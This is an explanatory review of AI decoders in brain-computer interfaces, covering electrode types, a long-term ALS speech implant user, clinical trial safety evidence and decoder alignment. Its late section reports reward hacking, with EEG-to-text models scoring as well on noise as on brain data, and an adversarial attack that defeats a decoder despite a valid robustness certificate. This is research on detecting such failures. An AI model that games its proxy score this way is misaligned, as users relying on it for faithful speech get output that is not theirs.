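# AI decoders in brain-computer interfaces: intent, agency, drift, privacy and oversight

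## How a brain-computer interface turns neural signals into words and actions

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records activity in a person's brain and converts it into an output such as text, a synthetic voice, the movement of a cursor or robotic arm, or a change in electrical stimulation of the brain. Most people who test implanted BCIs still form commands for speech and movement in their brains, but the commands no longer reach their muscles, usually because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that destroys motor nerve cells), a brainstem stroke or a spinal cord injury. The decoder, the central part of the system, is a learned model that uses the recorded signals to estimate what the user is trying to do or say. In many newer systems, further software, such as a language model, processes that estimate before the user sees a result.

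BrainGate, the longest-running trial of an implanted BCI, began in 2004. For years its users, like those of other early systems, mostly steered a cursor to letters on a screen. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* (Khan, Kallis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 41 studies, reports that users with spinal cord injuries typed up to about 24 characters a minute this way. The first systems to decode speech directly had tiny vocabularies. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) lists a 2015 system that chose among ten words and got about a quarter of them wrong even for its best participant. By 2023 one participant had reached 62 words a minute, compared with 120 to 150 in ordinary conversation.

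### Where the electrodes go

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode beside a neuron can pick up its individual spikes, while one farther away picks up only the summed voltage of a large population of neurons. Much of the difference between recording methods comes from that distance and the tissue in between.

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp, about 14 to 20 mm from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The skull weakens the signal and spreads it sideways. *Preserving Motor Features by Alternative Re‐Referencing to Remove Heart Artifact* gives EEG's spatial resolution as about 10 mm. Blinks and jaw movements also contaminate the recording. The method poses virtually no risk of injury, according to *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode*, but someone has to help the user set it up every day.

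Electrocorticography (ECoG) places a sheet of electrodes on the surface of the brain. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, stress its sensitivity to high-gamma activity, voltage fluctuations at 70 to 150 Hz that follow the firing of nearby neurons and carry information about movements of the lips, tongue and larynx. ECoG does not resolve single neurons. Surgeons have to go through the skull to place the electrodes, and *Advancing stroke rehabilitation*, a 2026 review, reports infection in roughly 1–3% of cases and symptomatic bleeding in 0–4% for electrodes under the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. These rates probably come largely from epilepsy patients, who have such electrodes for a short period of monitoring, whereas a BCI user might keep them for years.

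A third option is to record from inside a vein with the Stentrode, a mesh tube made by the company Synchron that carries up to 16 electrodes. *Endovascular approaches to neural interfacing* describes how doctors push it through a catheter from the jugular vein into the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein along the top of the brain, where it expands next to the motor cortex. The centre of the tube is then about 6 mm from the cortex on average. In *Measuring motor intent for BCI control*, Chetty, Bennett and colleagues (2026) recorded from a Stentrode and a scalp cap at the same time in one man with ALS. When he attempted a movement, the Stentrode's signal changed more per channel than the cap's, but only in some frequency bands and conditions. The Stentrode also picked up signals from his heartbeat, while the cap picked up signals from his eyes and face. Neither method reliably distinguished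 attempted movements of his left ankle from those of his right. The study had only one participant, and Synchron staff were among the researchers. So far the device has mainly been used for simple commands. In *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* (Chetty, Kacker and colleagues, 2025), participants produced a click by attempting to move their ankles or a hand.

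The most detailed signal comes from electrodes inside the cortex. The usual device is the Utah array, a square about 4 mm across with up to 96 needle-like electrodes. It records spikes from single neurons and small groups of neurons. In most of the research so far, the array has needed a connector that passes permanently through the scalp. Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues (2023), in *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface*, counted 68 device-related adverse events in 14 people over a combined 12,203 days. Six were serious, and about half of the 68 were skin problems around the connector or incision. They found no infection inside the skull, and no death or permanent disability due to the device. Two participants, both with earlier head injuries, had seizures four days after surgery. When surgeons removed one woman's array at the end of her participation,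 a small piece of cortex came out with it, with no clinical effect.

The safety records are too thin to rank the four methods by danger. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, note that the groups are small and sometimes overlap, and that studies measure exposure differently. The best data they cite on vein implants cover four people for twelve months. These patients took antiplatelet drugs (which make clots less likely) for the whole year and had no clots or blockages, but there were eight mild side effects. The researchers also warn that surface electrodes have a different long-term risk profile from penetrating ones, "not necessarily a lower one". The evidence on signal quality is clearer, and fast, reliable speech decoding still depends on electrodes in or on the brain.

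### From an attempted sentence to a voice

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech system that a man with ALS, known in the trial as T15, used at home for 19 months. He operates it by attempted speech, which means trying to talk, with or without making a sound. Suppose he tries to say "I left their keys there".

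Four arrays of 64 electrodes sit in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Hardware samples the voltage at each of the 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second, and software keeps the frequencies where spikes appear. The software computes two numbers, or features, for each electrode. The first is how often the voltage crosses a threshold set at −4.5 times that electrode's typical (root mean square) level, which roughly counts spikes. The second is the average power of the filtered signal. The software groups these features into 20-millisecond bins, so the attempted sentence becomes a series of 512-number lists, 50 per second.

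A neural network takes in this series and, every 80 milliseconds, outputs a probability for each of 41 classes: the 39 phonemes (speech sounds) of American English, silence, and a "blank", explained below. For the end of "keys", for example, it might give Z a probability only slightly higher than S.

Next comes a search for words. The software looks through sequences drawn from a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for those that fit the phoneme probabilities and are also plausible English. An n-gram language model, in essence a table of how often short runs of words occur in text, supplies the plausibility. Searches of this kind commonly score each candidate sentence *W* with a sum such as

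$$\text{score}(W) = \log P_{\text{neural}}(W \mid x) + \lambda \log P_{\text{language}}(W)$$

where *x* is the neural recording, the first term measures how well *W* fits it, the second is the language-model prior (how probable *W* is before anyone considers the neural evidence), and λ is a weight that the engineers choose. "Their" and "there" consist of the same phonemes, so the first term cannot separate them and the second has to decide. Here that is harmless. It becomes less so when the prior outweighs clear neural evidence, a problem of authorship.

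Words appear on the screen while T15 is still trying to speak, with an estimated lag of 160 to 240 milliseconds. Once he stops, the computer decodes the whole utterance again with a larger n-gram model, and a large language model rescores the best candidates. In the newest version, this takes a median of 1.8 seconds. He can then correct the text by looking at on-screen buttons, rate its accuracy, send it to his computer as typed text, or have a text-to-speech program read it aloud in a voice built to sound like his before the illness.

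Decoders that work without a language model give some idea of how much language models contribute. In *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained a network to turn cortical recordings directly into letters, with no external language model. It got 23.8% of characters wrong, while T15's system gets more than 99% of words right on prompted sentences. The two decoders also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the language model's contribution, but that contribution is unlikely to be small.

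### Steering a cursor

T15 also moves a cursor, using the same electrodes. Here the decoder outputs a velocity, a direction and a speed, a hundred times a second. Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, give the rule for the linear version he used first:

$$v_t = \alpha v_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\beta D f_t$$

Here, *f* is the list of 512 features in the current 10-millisecond bin, and *D* is a learned table of weights that turns those features into a horizontal and a vertical speed. The gain β sets how fast the cursor moves overall. The smoothing term α sets how much of the previous velocity carries over. At 0.9, a value the team often used, the influence of any one bin halves in about 70 milliseconds. More smoothing makes the cursor steadier but slower to turn. A separate decoder detects clicks, and the computer acts only when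 at least 80% of the bins in a 70-millisecond window indicate a click.

The decoding doesn't have to be exact. If the cursor drifts left of a button, T15 sees the drift and pushes right, so a decoder with a steady bias can still be quite usable.

### Labels from people who cannot move or speak

A decoder learns from examples that pair neural signals with the correct words or movements. For a healthy speaker, an audio recording provides the words. T15 cannot produce intelligible speech or move a mouse, so the researchers tell him what to attempt and use that instruction as the label.

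For speech, a sentence appears on the screen and he tries to say it. A pronunciation dictionary converts the sentence to phonemes. This gives the order of the sounds but not their timing, and the usual remedy is a training method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Take the word "key", with the phonemes K and IY, spread over five time steps. The network might output K, K, blank, IY, IY, or blank, K, IY, IY, blank. If one merges repeats and deletes blanks, both paths reduce to K, IY. CTC adds up the probabilities of all paths π that reduce to the correct sequence *y*, a set written *A(y)*, and training minimises

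$$L = -\log \sum_{\pi \in A(y)} p(\pi \mid x)$$

so the network becomes better at producing the right sounds in the right order, and nobody has to mark when each one began. Later on, sentences from T15's own conversations join the training data if he has confirmed that the text is correct.

During cursor calibration, a target lights up and T15 attempts to move towards it. Singer-Clark and colleagues assume that he always intends to move straight to the target, and fit *D* to that direction by linear regression. At first the computer moves the cursor while he tries to move along with it. The program refits the decoder every two or three seconds and continually measures the error, which is the angle between the decoded direction and the true direction to the target. Guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees. Once the error falls below 80 degrees, the cursor starts to follow a weighted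 mixture of the decoder's output and a pull towards the target. The pull is gone when the error reaches 60 degrees. In T15's first session, the pull was gone after 34 seconds, and he reached a target on his own six seconds later.

The weakness of relying on instructions is that they only stand in for the user's intentions. A user may be distracted, start late or try something else. Researchers first told T15 to imagine moving a mouse with his right hand. He later reported that he had stopped thinking about a hand and moved the cursor by "intuition", and he could still control it. Free conversation has no prompts, so the only evidence of what the user intended is their own judgment of the text.

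### Closed loop

In an open loop, the decoder's output doesn't affect what the user does next, as when the computer moves the cursor during the first seconds of calibration. In a closed loop, the output returns to the user, or to the brain directly through stimulation, and so changes the signals the decoder reads next. Cursor control is a tight closed loop because the user watches the cursor and adjusts. Speech is a looser loop, and Card and colleagues call their speech system quasi-open loop. Their participant, T15, sees the words as they appear but makes most of his corrections after the sentence is finished. Card and colleagues saw no temporary dip in accuracy when they replaced one network with another.

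Khajehnejad and colleagues note that changes in the delay or accuracy of feedback can alter neural activity even when the task stays the same. A new decoder may therefore perform better or worse with a live user than it did in tests on old recordings, because the user will react to its particular mistakes.

### The decoder and the assistance layer

An assistance layer is software added to the decoder that completes, corrects or carries out what it decoded. The pull towards the target in T15's calibration is a very simple example. The program has the coordinates of the right target during calibration, but in ordinary use it has to estimate the user's goal. A copilot for a robot arm estimates which cup the user is reaching for and straightens the arm's path, and a language model estimates which sentence the user has begun.

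Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argues that standard scores do not separate the decoder's contribution from that of the assistance. If a robotic arm reaches the cup because the copilot did most of the steering, the success rate rises but the user's part becomes unclear. Nagarajan proposes holding the decoded neural evidence constant and varying only the assistance, for example by comparing the decoder alone with the decoder plus completion. The decoder and the assistance can be hard to separate, as in T15's system, where the n-gram model takes part in the search from the first displayed word and the only unassisted output to compare with is phoneme probabilities. It seems most useful in that system to draw the line between the network that estimates sounds from brain signals and the models that choose words.

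The point at which an estimate becomes an act also matters. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) distinguishes control over releasing speech from control over how it is expressed, and notes that a confirmation step can stop an unwanted utterance but takes time and can interrupt a conversation. T15's words appear on the screen automatically, but the system speaks them only after he selects the voice.

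A brain-computer interface is aligned when its output serves what the user means and wants. Oversight means that users, clinicians or regulators can detect and correct failures. A narrow decoder has no goals of its own, but Bindra (2026) argues in *When Certificates Fail* that misalignment still arises, because training minimises a measurable error while the user's welfare also includes things this error doesn't measure, such as privacy and reliable expression. Oversight is harder here than for most software because a person who depends on the device to speak may have no other quick way to report its mistakes.

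## What clinical trials have shown and what they have not measured

Much of the evidence for speech BCIs now comes from one man, T15, who has since let the researchers name him as Casey Harrell. When he joined the BrainGate2 trial in 2023, at 45, he could move only his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck. He could communicate at 6.8 words a minute through a trained interpreter, or 6.3 by typing with a head-controlled mouse. *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, by Harrell and Card, describes his daily routine with the implant, which he used to write his parts of the account.

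### Nearly two years with one user

For the first nine months after surgery, T15 could use the system only when a research assistant was there to set it up. On day 281, after a change to the trial's investigational device exemption (IDE, the US permission to test an unapproved medical device in people), his care partners began connecting him themselves. His average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day, and he used the system on 364 of the next 397 days. Card and colleagues count 3,801 hours of use up to day 678. Their abstract says no researchers were present during these hours, but the daily averages suggest that around 300 of them came from the supervised months.

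In that time T15 produced 183,060 sentences, totaling 1,960,163 words, at an average of 56 words a minute, which amounts to about 580 hours of attempted speech. The remaining hours were spent on computer use, corrections and idle time with the system on.

From day 358, T15 also steered his computer's cursor with the implant, for about two hours a day. The researchers compared the implant with an eye tracker, which needs no surgery. They scored both in bits per second, a measure that combines speed, accuracy and the number of targets. On a grid of 196 small squares, the implant scored 2.90 and the eye tracker 0.80. On a grid of 36 larger squares, the implant scored 1.67 and the eye tracker 2.59. T15 selects large on-screen buttons with his eyes and uses the neural cursor mostly for his computer.

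Harrell has described some aspects of using the system that these figures don't measure. Each morning his wife starts the computers, cleans the skain around the two connectors on his head and plugs him in, which he calls unpaid labour. Card and colleagues report that the daily set-up takes about 20 minutes. After about five minutes of calibration, he can talk. He reads to his daughter, helps with problems at school and takes part in noisy conversations, which was impossible when someone had to interpret for him in a nearly silent room. Card and colleagues report that he kept a full-time job during the study, and Harrell says he now consults part time. He finds the routine a little boring, which he takes as a good sign. He would like the system to be portable and wireless, and to produce a voice directly instead of going through text.

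### From 99% of words to 53% of sentences

The accuracy figure most often cited for this system is 99.2% of words. It comes from a copy task, in which T15 tries to say a sentence shown on a screen and the researchers compare the output with that sentence. When he rated his own sentences at home, the result looked much worse. He marked 53.3% as correct at once, corrected another 12.9%, and called 26.1% mostly correct. He marked the remaining 7.7% or so, about 14,000 sentences, as incorrect.

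Part of the difference is simply that one figure counts words and the other counts whole sentences. If each word has the same chance *a* of being right, and errors are independent of each other, then the chance that a sentence of *n* words has no errors is

$$P(\text{perfect}) = a^n$$

T15's sentences averaged 10.7 words. An accuracy of 99.2% per word would therefore give about 92% perfect sentences.

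Another part of the difference comes from how T15 speaks. At first he made sounds as he tried to talk, but he later switched to moving his face silently, which tired him less. In the copy task, he exceeded 99% accuracy at about 31 words a minute with sound, and reached 96.5% at about 50 words a minute silently. At 96.5% accuracy, the same formula gives 68% perfect sentences, so the change in speaking style could account for 24 of the 39 percentage points between 92% and 53%. The 99.2% accuracy and the 56 words a minute are also separate results, since he achieved the first in the copy task and the second in free conversation.

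The remaining 15 points are harder to divide among causes. The formula gives 53.3% perfect sentences only if word accuracy is about 94%. Card and colleagues link lower accuracy at home to fatigue, speaking rate, sentence length and topic. The decoder was also an older version for most of that time, because the team didn't install the one that reached 99.2% until day 600. They didn't formally compare the old and new versions, so nobody can say how much the replacement helped.

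Two other factors, strict rating and long utterances, explain less of the lower home-use result than they seem to. T15 didn't count a sentence as correct if it had "cats" in place of "cat", but the copy task also counts that as an error, so his strictness can't explain why home use came out lower. It does mean that a listener might have understood many of the sentences he didn't rate as correct. He also often ran several sentences together, and at 96.5% accuracy a 50-word utterance would come out perfect only 17% of the time. These long utterances lower the sentence score, but the 10.7-word average already includes them.

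The estimate of 94% is probably a little high, because real errors tend to cluster, for example late in the day or around an unusual name. Suppose the decoder gets two words wrong across two ten-word sentences. One sentence is still perfect if both errors fall in the other, but neither is perfect if the errors are split between them. Clustering therefore leaves more perfect sentences for the same number of wrong words, so a score of 53.3% is compatible with a word accuracy somewhat below 94%.

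Neither measure captures how much an error matters. T15 used "mostly correct" for sentences with at least about two-thirds of the words right. One of these, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", is fluent and grammatical, so a listener could not tell which words were wrong. When he corrected a sentence, he changed 1.3 words on average. He left about twice as many sentences at "mostly correct" as he corrected, perhaps because the listener had already understood or because correcting takes effort, but the ratings don't show which.

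T15's ratings also had no independent check. He reported pressing the wrong rating button for fewer than 1% of sentences, and he had reason to be careful because the system learned from his ratings. The figures also exclude anything he said in privacy mode, which saves no data. For these reasons, the 53.3% figure is less exact than the 99.2% figure, but a prospective user can learn more from it about ordinary life with the device.

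### The other trials

*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (Dohle, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 112 studies published between 2000 and 2024. Some participants appeared in more than one paper, and the studies covered only 57 different people. Conference talks, press releases and correspondence with researchers added 23 more, for a total of 80. Of the 112 studies, 71 had a single participant, and 79% of the people in the published studies were men.

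BrainGate has the largest published safety record. Its first pilot implanted devices in four people, two with spinal cord injuries, one after a brainstem stroke and one with ALS, according to *Brain-computer interface*, a 2026 review for clinicians. By the end of 2021 the total had reached 14. The main endpoint was narrow, counting only serious device-related events in the first year that led to removal of the device, death or a permanent increase in disability. Rubin and colleagues found no such events. Twelve people stayed in the trial for more than a year, and the other two died of complications of ALS before the year was up. T15 joined after this count ended. He has four arrays, while the people counted had one or two each, so the record does not fully cover a system like his.

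Synchron has run two early trials of its first-generation Stentrode, SWITCH in Australia and COMMAND in the United States, with ten implants in all. In SWITCH, whose safety results are peer-reviewed, four people went twelve months without clots or blockages. Xing and colleagues also report that the electrodes had moved by an average of 0.45 mm and that there were eight mild side effects: four cases of bruising, two of anaemia, one haematoma and one case of fatigue after the operation.

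In June 2026 Synchron was preparing a pivotal trial, the larger study meant to supply the main evidence for marketing approval, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). Five months later it had paused enrollment in its trial of the second-generation device, as the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reports in *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). The problem was the performance of the lead, the wire that runs from the electrodes in the vein to the electronics under the skin of the chest. Synchron had found no safety problem at that point, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not asked for the pause. But results from one generation of hardware may not apply to the next.

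Neuralink has implanted more people than either, but has published less about them. Its device records from flexible threads that a robot inserts into the cortex. On November 25, 2026, the company announced FDA permission to start LINK, which it calls the first US pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants by then and that people with ALS may be eligible for LINK. The announcement did not give the number of participants or the length of the study. The news aggregator AiSeek, in *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), reports that the trial will assess safety and effectiveness and follow participants for 24 months. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page has testimonials from three earlier participants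 but no outcome figures. One of the three writes that he found work through the implant, but the testimonials don't show how the other participants have fared.

Paradromics is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 it announced that the first person with its fully implanted device, a woman with motor neuron disease, had answered open questions and talked to her grandchildren by phone in words she chose herself. Free conversation is a harder test than copying sentences, but the evidence here is a company's account of one person.

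| Trial | People with implants | What it set out to assess | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, 2004–2021 | 14 | Serious device-related harm in the first year | Peer-reviewed |
| Synchron, first generation | 10 | Safety over 12 months, simple device control | SWITCH safety results peer-reviewed |
| Neuralink, early studies | More than 30 | Safety, control of devices, speech | Mainly company statements and testimonials |
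| Neuralink LINK | Number not announced | Safety and effectiveness in ALS | Approved to start, no results |
| Paradromics, early feasibility | 1 described | Real-time speech and text | Company announcement |

When Dohle and colleagues wrote their review, no regulator had approved an implanted BCI for routine use. China's regulator did so in March 2026, when it approved NEO, an implant made by Neuracle. NEO's electrodes rest on the dura instead of entering the brain, and people with spinal cord injuries use it to operate a glove that opens and closes a paralysed hand, so the approval has little bearing on speech decoders. Dohle and colleagues, who searched for papers in English up to December 2024, found only two eligible studies from China, both from Zhejiang University and neither from the NEO team.

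### How far the safety record goes

A result of zero can mean very different things depending on how many people a trial followed. If *n* people each face the same risk *p*, the chance that none of them suffers the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest risk that a result of zero can still reasonably hide:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

None of BrainGate's 14 participants developed an infection inside the skull, but that result is compatible with a true risk of up to 19% per person over the follow-up period. None of the four people in SWITCH had a blocked vein, which is compatible with a risk of up to 53% over the same kind of period. The true risks are probably much lower, but the trials are too small to show this, so the evidence has to come from what is known about similar devices.

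Rubin and colleagues describe BrainGate's safety as comparable with that of deep brain stimulation, an established treatment that also uses implanted electrodes. Large studies of deep brain stimulation report infection in 3–5% of patients. The BrainGate data don't contradict the comparison, but if the true risk were 4%, a group of 14 would have a better than even chance of having no infections. The researchers calculate that their study had less than a 1% chance of detecting a doubling in the background rate of infection inside the skull.

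It can also be hard to tell whether the device caused an adverse event. BrainGate's 14 participants had 342, and the investigators judged 274 of them unrelated to the device. Most of these were problems common in people with paralysis, such as pneumonia and urinary infections. The device's role was much less clear when a man with locked-in syndrome, who had lost nearly all voluntary movement after a stroke, developed continuous seizures more than 18 months after surgery. He had no history of seizures, and his doctors never found the cause. Recordings placed the origin in the temporal lobe, away from the array. He recovered and returned to the research about four months later. With a control group, the investigators could have checked how often such seizures occur in similar people without an implant, but it would be unethical to perform brain surgery on volunteers and leave them without a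 working device.

Combining the trials does not solve the problem of small numbers, because they report events in different units. Xing and colleagues point out that one report counts events per participant-day, another per participant over a year, and a third per pulse of electrical stimulation. The third covered five people and more than 170 million pulses, and recorded 53 sensations that outlasted the stimulation, none of them painful. These figures can't be converted to a common rate without knowing which participants had repeated events and how much each one used the device. Reviews also differ on how many people have implants. One that Xing and colleagues cite found 67, and another, with wider criteria, found 214.

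A device can also work well despite being damaged. Xing and colleagues describe an examination of 980 electrodes that surgeons removed from three people after 956 to 2,130 days. The coatings, insulation and tips had deteriorated, and how this damage related to electrical performance depended on the type of electrode. Steady decoding is therefore weak evidence about the condition of the implant or the tissue around it.

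### What one participant can establish

BrainGate and the studies of T15 have no control groups and are open-label, so everyone involved knows who has the device. Rubin and colleagues grade their safety evidence as Class IV, the lowest of the four classes that neurologists use. How much these limitations matter depends on the claim.

T15's results are very good evidence that an implant can restore fast communication to a person with advanced ALS. His communication rate rose from under 7 words a minute to 56. A control group would add almost nothing to this evidence, because speech does not return by itself in ALS and a placebo effect cannot make a computer print the right sentence from a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

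T15's case tells us much less about how many other people would do as well. By the same arithmetic as before, one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Other people have used speech BCIs, so there is more evidence than this one case, but successful cases may be more likely to be published. T15 also had unusually extensive support, including a wife who could connect him each day and engineers who kept changing the software at his request. Card and colleagues say they don't know whether the results will extend to other people, implant sites or diseases.

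The design is weakest for outcomes that depend on judgment. Harrell calls the researchers friends and helped shape the system he rated. There is no sign that he rated it dishonestly, but he may have been more lenient than a stranger because he knew the system, or harsher because he was told to be strict.

Researchers could fix some of this without a placebo operation. They could switch between two versions of a decoder without telling the user which one is running, then compare the ratings. Each participant could also alternate between the BCI and the best available alternative. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust*, a 2026 article on what the field can learn from deep brain stimulation, calls for such comparisons with eye tracking and switch scanning, in which a user picks from options that a computer highlights in turn. It suggests measuring speed and accuracy in natural conversation, hours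 of daily use, the burden on caregivers and quality of life. These comparisons matter because in T15's cursor test, the eye tracker outperformed the BCI whenever the targets were large.

### Outcomes that trials seldom measure

The pivotal trials will have few earlier studies to guide their choice of clinical endpoints. In the review by Dohle and colleagues, 69.6% of studies reported the decoder's performance and 62.5% reported the participant's performance on a task, such as hitting targets. Only 20 studies (17.9%) measured a clinical outcome, and they used many different scales. Most of these scales assess grip, balance, independence, mood or satisfaction with a device. None of them was designed to count outputs that the user didn't intend.

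Unintended output is easy to miss even in a study as detailed as T15's. His decoder runs all the time and has to detect when he is trying to speak. If it starts when he isn't, the best label he can give the result is "incorrect", the same label he would give a real sentence that came out garbled. But he knows that a garbled sentence needs repair, whereas he may not be looking at the screen when the decoder starts by mistake. Copy tasks reveal little about false starts, because the participant is supposed to be speaking. Cursor tests have a similar gap, since there is always a target that the user wants to hit. Trials could easily add a count of the words and clicks that a system produces per hour while its user is resting, listening or thinking about something else.

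Accuracy does not measure the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing an action oneself. A high success rate can come from a copilot's steering as well as from the user's. Questionnaires about living with an assistive device come closest to measuring the sense of agency, but they cover the device in general rather than particular actions.

T15's strictest rating partly measures authorship, meaning whether an utterance is the person's own. He was to use it only when the text was exactly what he had tried to say. Nobody appears to have tested authorship for sentences with lower ratings. When he rates a sentence "mostly correct" and has the computer speak it, he may have accepted the decoder's wording as good enough, or he may have given up on a conversation that had moved on.

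Users can also lose a device they depend on. Harrell writes that he "cannot fathom" his life without his system. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who used a fully implanted system at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was the only way she could start a conversation. She used it less after about the sixth year, and stopped seven and a half years after surgery because her control had become unreliable. Her doctors found no technical fault. A trial that counts only surgical complications and broken hardware would not record that she had lost a function she had come to depend on.

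Losing access can matter even to someone who gains little from the device. When the man with unexplained seizures was in hospital, his doctors had to decide whether to remove his array, and they advised against it on medical grounds. His family added that he had often said he enjoyed contributing to the research, and that he would be sad to lose it. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the trial began on the assumption that participants would not benefit personally, and that this assumption did not capture everything at stake in the decision.

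Xing and colleagues propose a framework that would record such losses. It would keep one file on each participant, from a baseline before surgery through the operation, recovery and years of use until use ends. Every trial would collect the same small set of data, with additions for each type of implant, such as the state of the vein for a Stentrode or of the skin around a connector. A participant with a new symptom would get a medical assessment without waiting for the next scheduled visit. After a purely technical change, such as a fall in decoding accuracy, the trial team would repeat the test under the same conditions and begin a clinical review if the change persisted. The file would stay open until it contained a final status, for example that surgeons removed the implant, that it remains in place unused, or that the participant lost support for it.

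The proposal treats a decoder update as a change to the device. Researchers would log when each version started and stopped, and how long the participant used it. This would separate T15's sentences from before and after day 600, which the overall figure of 53.3% combines. The framework is untested. Before it becomes a standard, Xing and colleagues want trials at several centres to show that it catches important events without burdening participants.

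It would also require a working fallback that the participant has tried before surgery. When T15 enrolled, his fallbacks were the interpreter and the head mouse. Both gave him fewer than seven words a minute and relied on muscles that ALS continues to weaken.

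## Alignment: how a decoder's training objective can depart from its user's interests

T15's speech decoder learned by reducing one number, its training loss. A person who depends on such a decoder wants sentences that express what they meant and no output when they aren't trying to talk. Lowering the loss usually serves these interests, which is why the method works, and alignment problems are the cases where it doesn't.

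Bindra gives a notation for the mismatch. A decoder works in two steps:

$$z = f_\theta(x), \qquad a = g_\phi(z)$$

Here *x* is a short stretch of recorded signal. The encoder *f* compresses it into a list of numbers *z*, and *g* turns *z* into an output *a*, such as a letter or a cursor command. Training adjusts the weights θ and φ to minimise

$$L_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(a_i, y_i)$$

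where *N* is the number of training examples, *aᵢ* is the decoder's output for example *i*, *yᵢ* is the label for that example, and ℓ is the penalty when the two differ. For the other side, Bindra writes *W(x, a)*, the user's welfare when the decoder responds to signal *x* with output *a*. It covers faithful expression, safe behaviour when the signal is poor, and protection of private information. The alignment problem is that minimising the loss need not maximise *W*.

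One reason is that the penalty ignores meaning. "Can" and "can't" differ by a single phoneme, and a phoneme loss penalizes a missing T in "can't" about as much as one in "carrot", though only the first error reverses the sentence's meaning. The two errors would score very differently under *W*, but nobody, including Bindra, has a formula for it. Any test of alignment therefore has to use some other measurable stand-in, which can also be wrong.

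### High scores from random noise

In AI research, reward hacking means raising a proxy score while the true objective gets worse. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof that essentially any non-trivial proxy can be hacked in this way. The proof doesn't show that training will lead to such hacking. In one branch of brain decoding, though, training produced something close to it, with decoders that scored well without using the brain signal.

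EEG-to-text decoders are meant to recover sentences from scalp recordings. Many were trained on ZuCo, a set of recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. The training loss rewards a model for predicting each word from the EEG and the correct preceding words. Supplying those preceding words is called teacher forcing, and several teams also did it during testing. A language model can do fairly well at this task by ignoring the EEG and guessing each word from the ones before it.

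In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the EEG with random numbers in both training and testing. They scored the output with BLEU-1, which measures how many output words match the original text. With teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words as it predicts each new one, a model based on the language model BART scored 39.3 with real EEG and 39.7 with noise. Without teacher forcing, it scored 13.7 and 14.2. Given real EEG from someone reading a lukewarm film review, the model wrote that a man had won election to the US House of Representatives in 1946.

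Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, compared eight models on ZuCo and again found no statistical difference between EEG and noise. They partly blamed the data, because EEG changes from day to day and ZuCo has no repeated readings of the same sentence by the same person. In their own dataset, people silently recalled each sentence 4 or 16 times. The correlation between the BART model's output and a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning was 14.9% with EEG and 6.0% with noise.

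That gap needs checking because, for all eight models, the noise scores on the new dataset match those on ZuCo to two decimal places. That would be a strange coincidence if the team had run the control separately on each dataset. A correlation of 15% is also far too low for readable text.

T15's system can't be succeeding this way, because nobody feeds it the correct preceding words, and a language model alone could not predict 99% of the words in a sentence that wasn't in its training data. But the noise control takes little effort, and researchers could run it on any decoder with a strong language model.

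### A robustness certificate that could not fail

Bindra ran three audits on public scalp recordings. The first concerned robustness certificates, which are mathematical guarantees about how a network responds to small disturbances in its input. The certificate here rests on the Lipschitz constant *L*, an upper limit on how much the network can amplify a change:

$$\|m(x+\delta) - m(x)\| \le L\varepsilon \quad \text{whenever } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

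The function *m* is the whole decoder, δ is the disturbance, ε is the largest disturbance allowed, and the double bars denote the size of a change.

The recordings came from nine people who imagined one of four movements. EEGNet, a small network with 2,484 weights, identified the movement 59.4% of the time in a later session, compared with 25% for guessing. An attack program searched for the most harmful disturbance of each permitted size, ε. Accuracy fell to 33.7% at ε = 0.25 and to about 3% at ε = 1. The certificate stayed valid for all nine people at every size tested.

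Both results can be true because the certificate limits how far the scores move, and a small movement within that limit can change which score is highest. Suppose the network gives "left hand" a score of 2.0 and "right hand" 1.8. If *L* is 10 and ε is 0.25, the scores can move by a distance of up to 2.5 under the certificate. If the attack lowers the first score by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.15, a distance of about 0.21, the decoder picks the wrong hand.

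A guarantee about the class has to take into account the margin, the winner's lead over the runner-up. The lead shrinks fastest when one score falls by *t* and the other rises by *t*. It then loses 2*t*, while the scores as a whole move a distance of √2 *t*. The lead can therefore shrink by at most √2 times the distance moved, and the class is safe if

$$\text{margin} > \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$$

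In the example, the lead is only 0.2 but would have to exceed 3.5. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) builds this condition into training by adding a bonus to every wrong class's score, so that the right class has to win by a wide margin.

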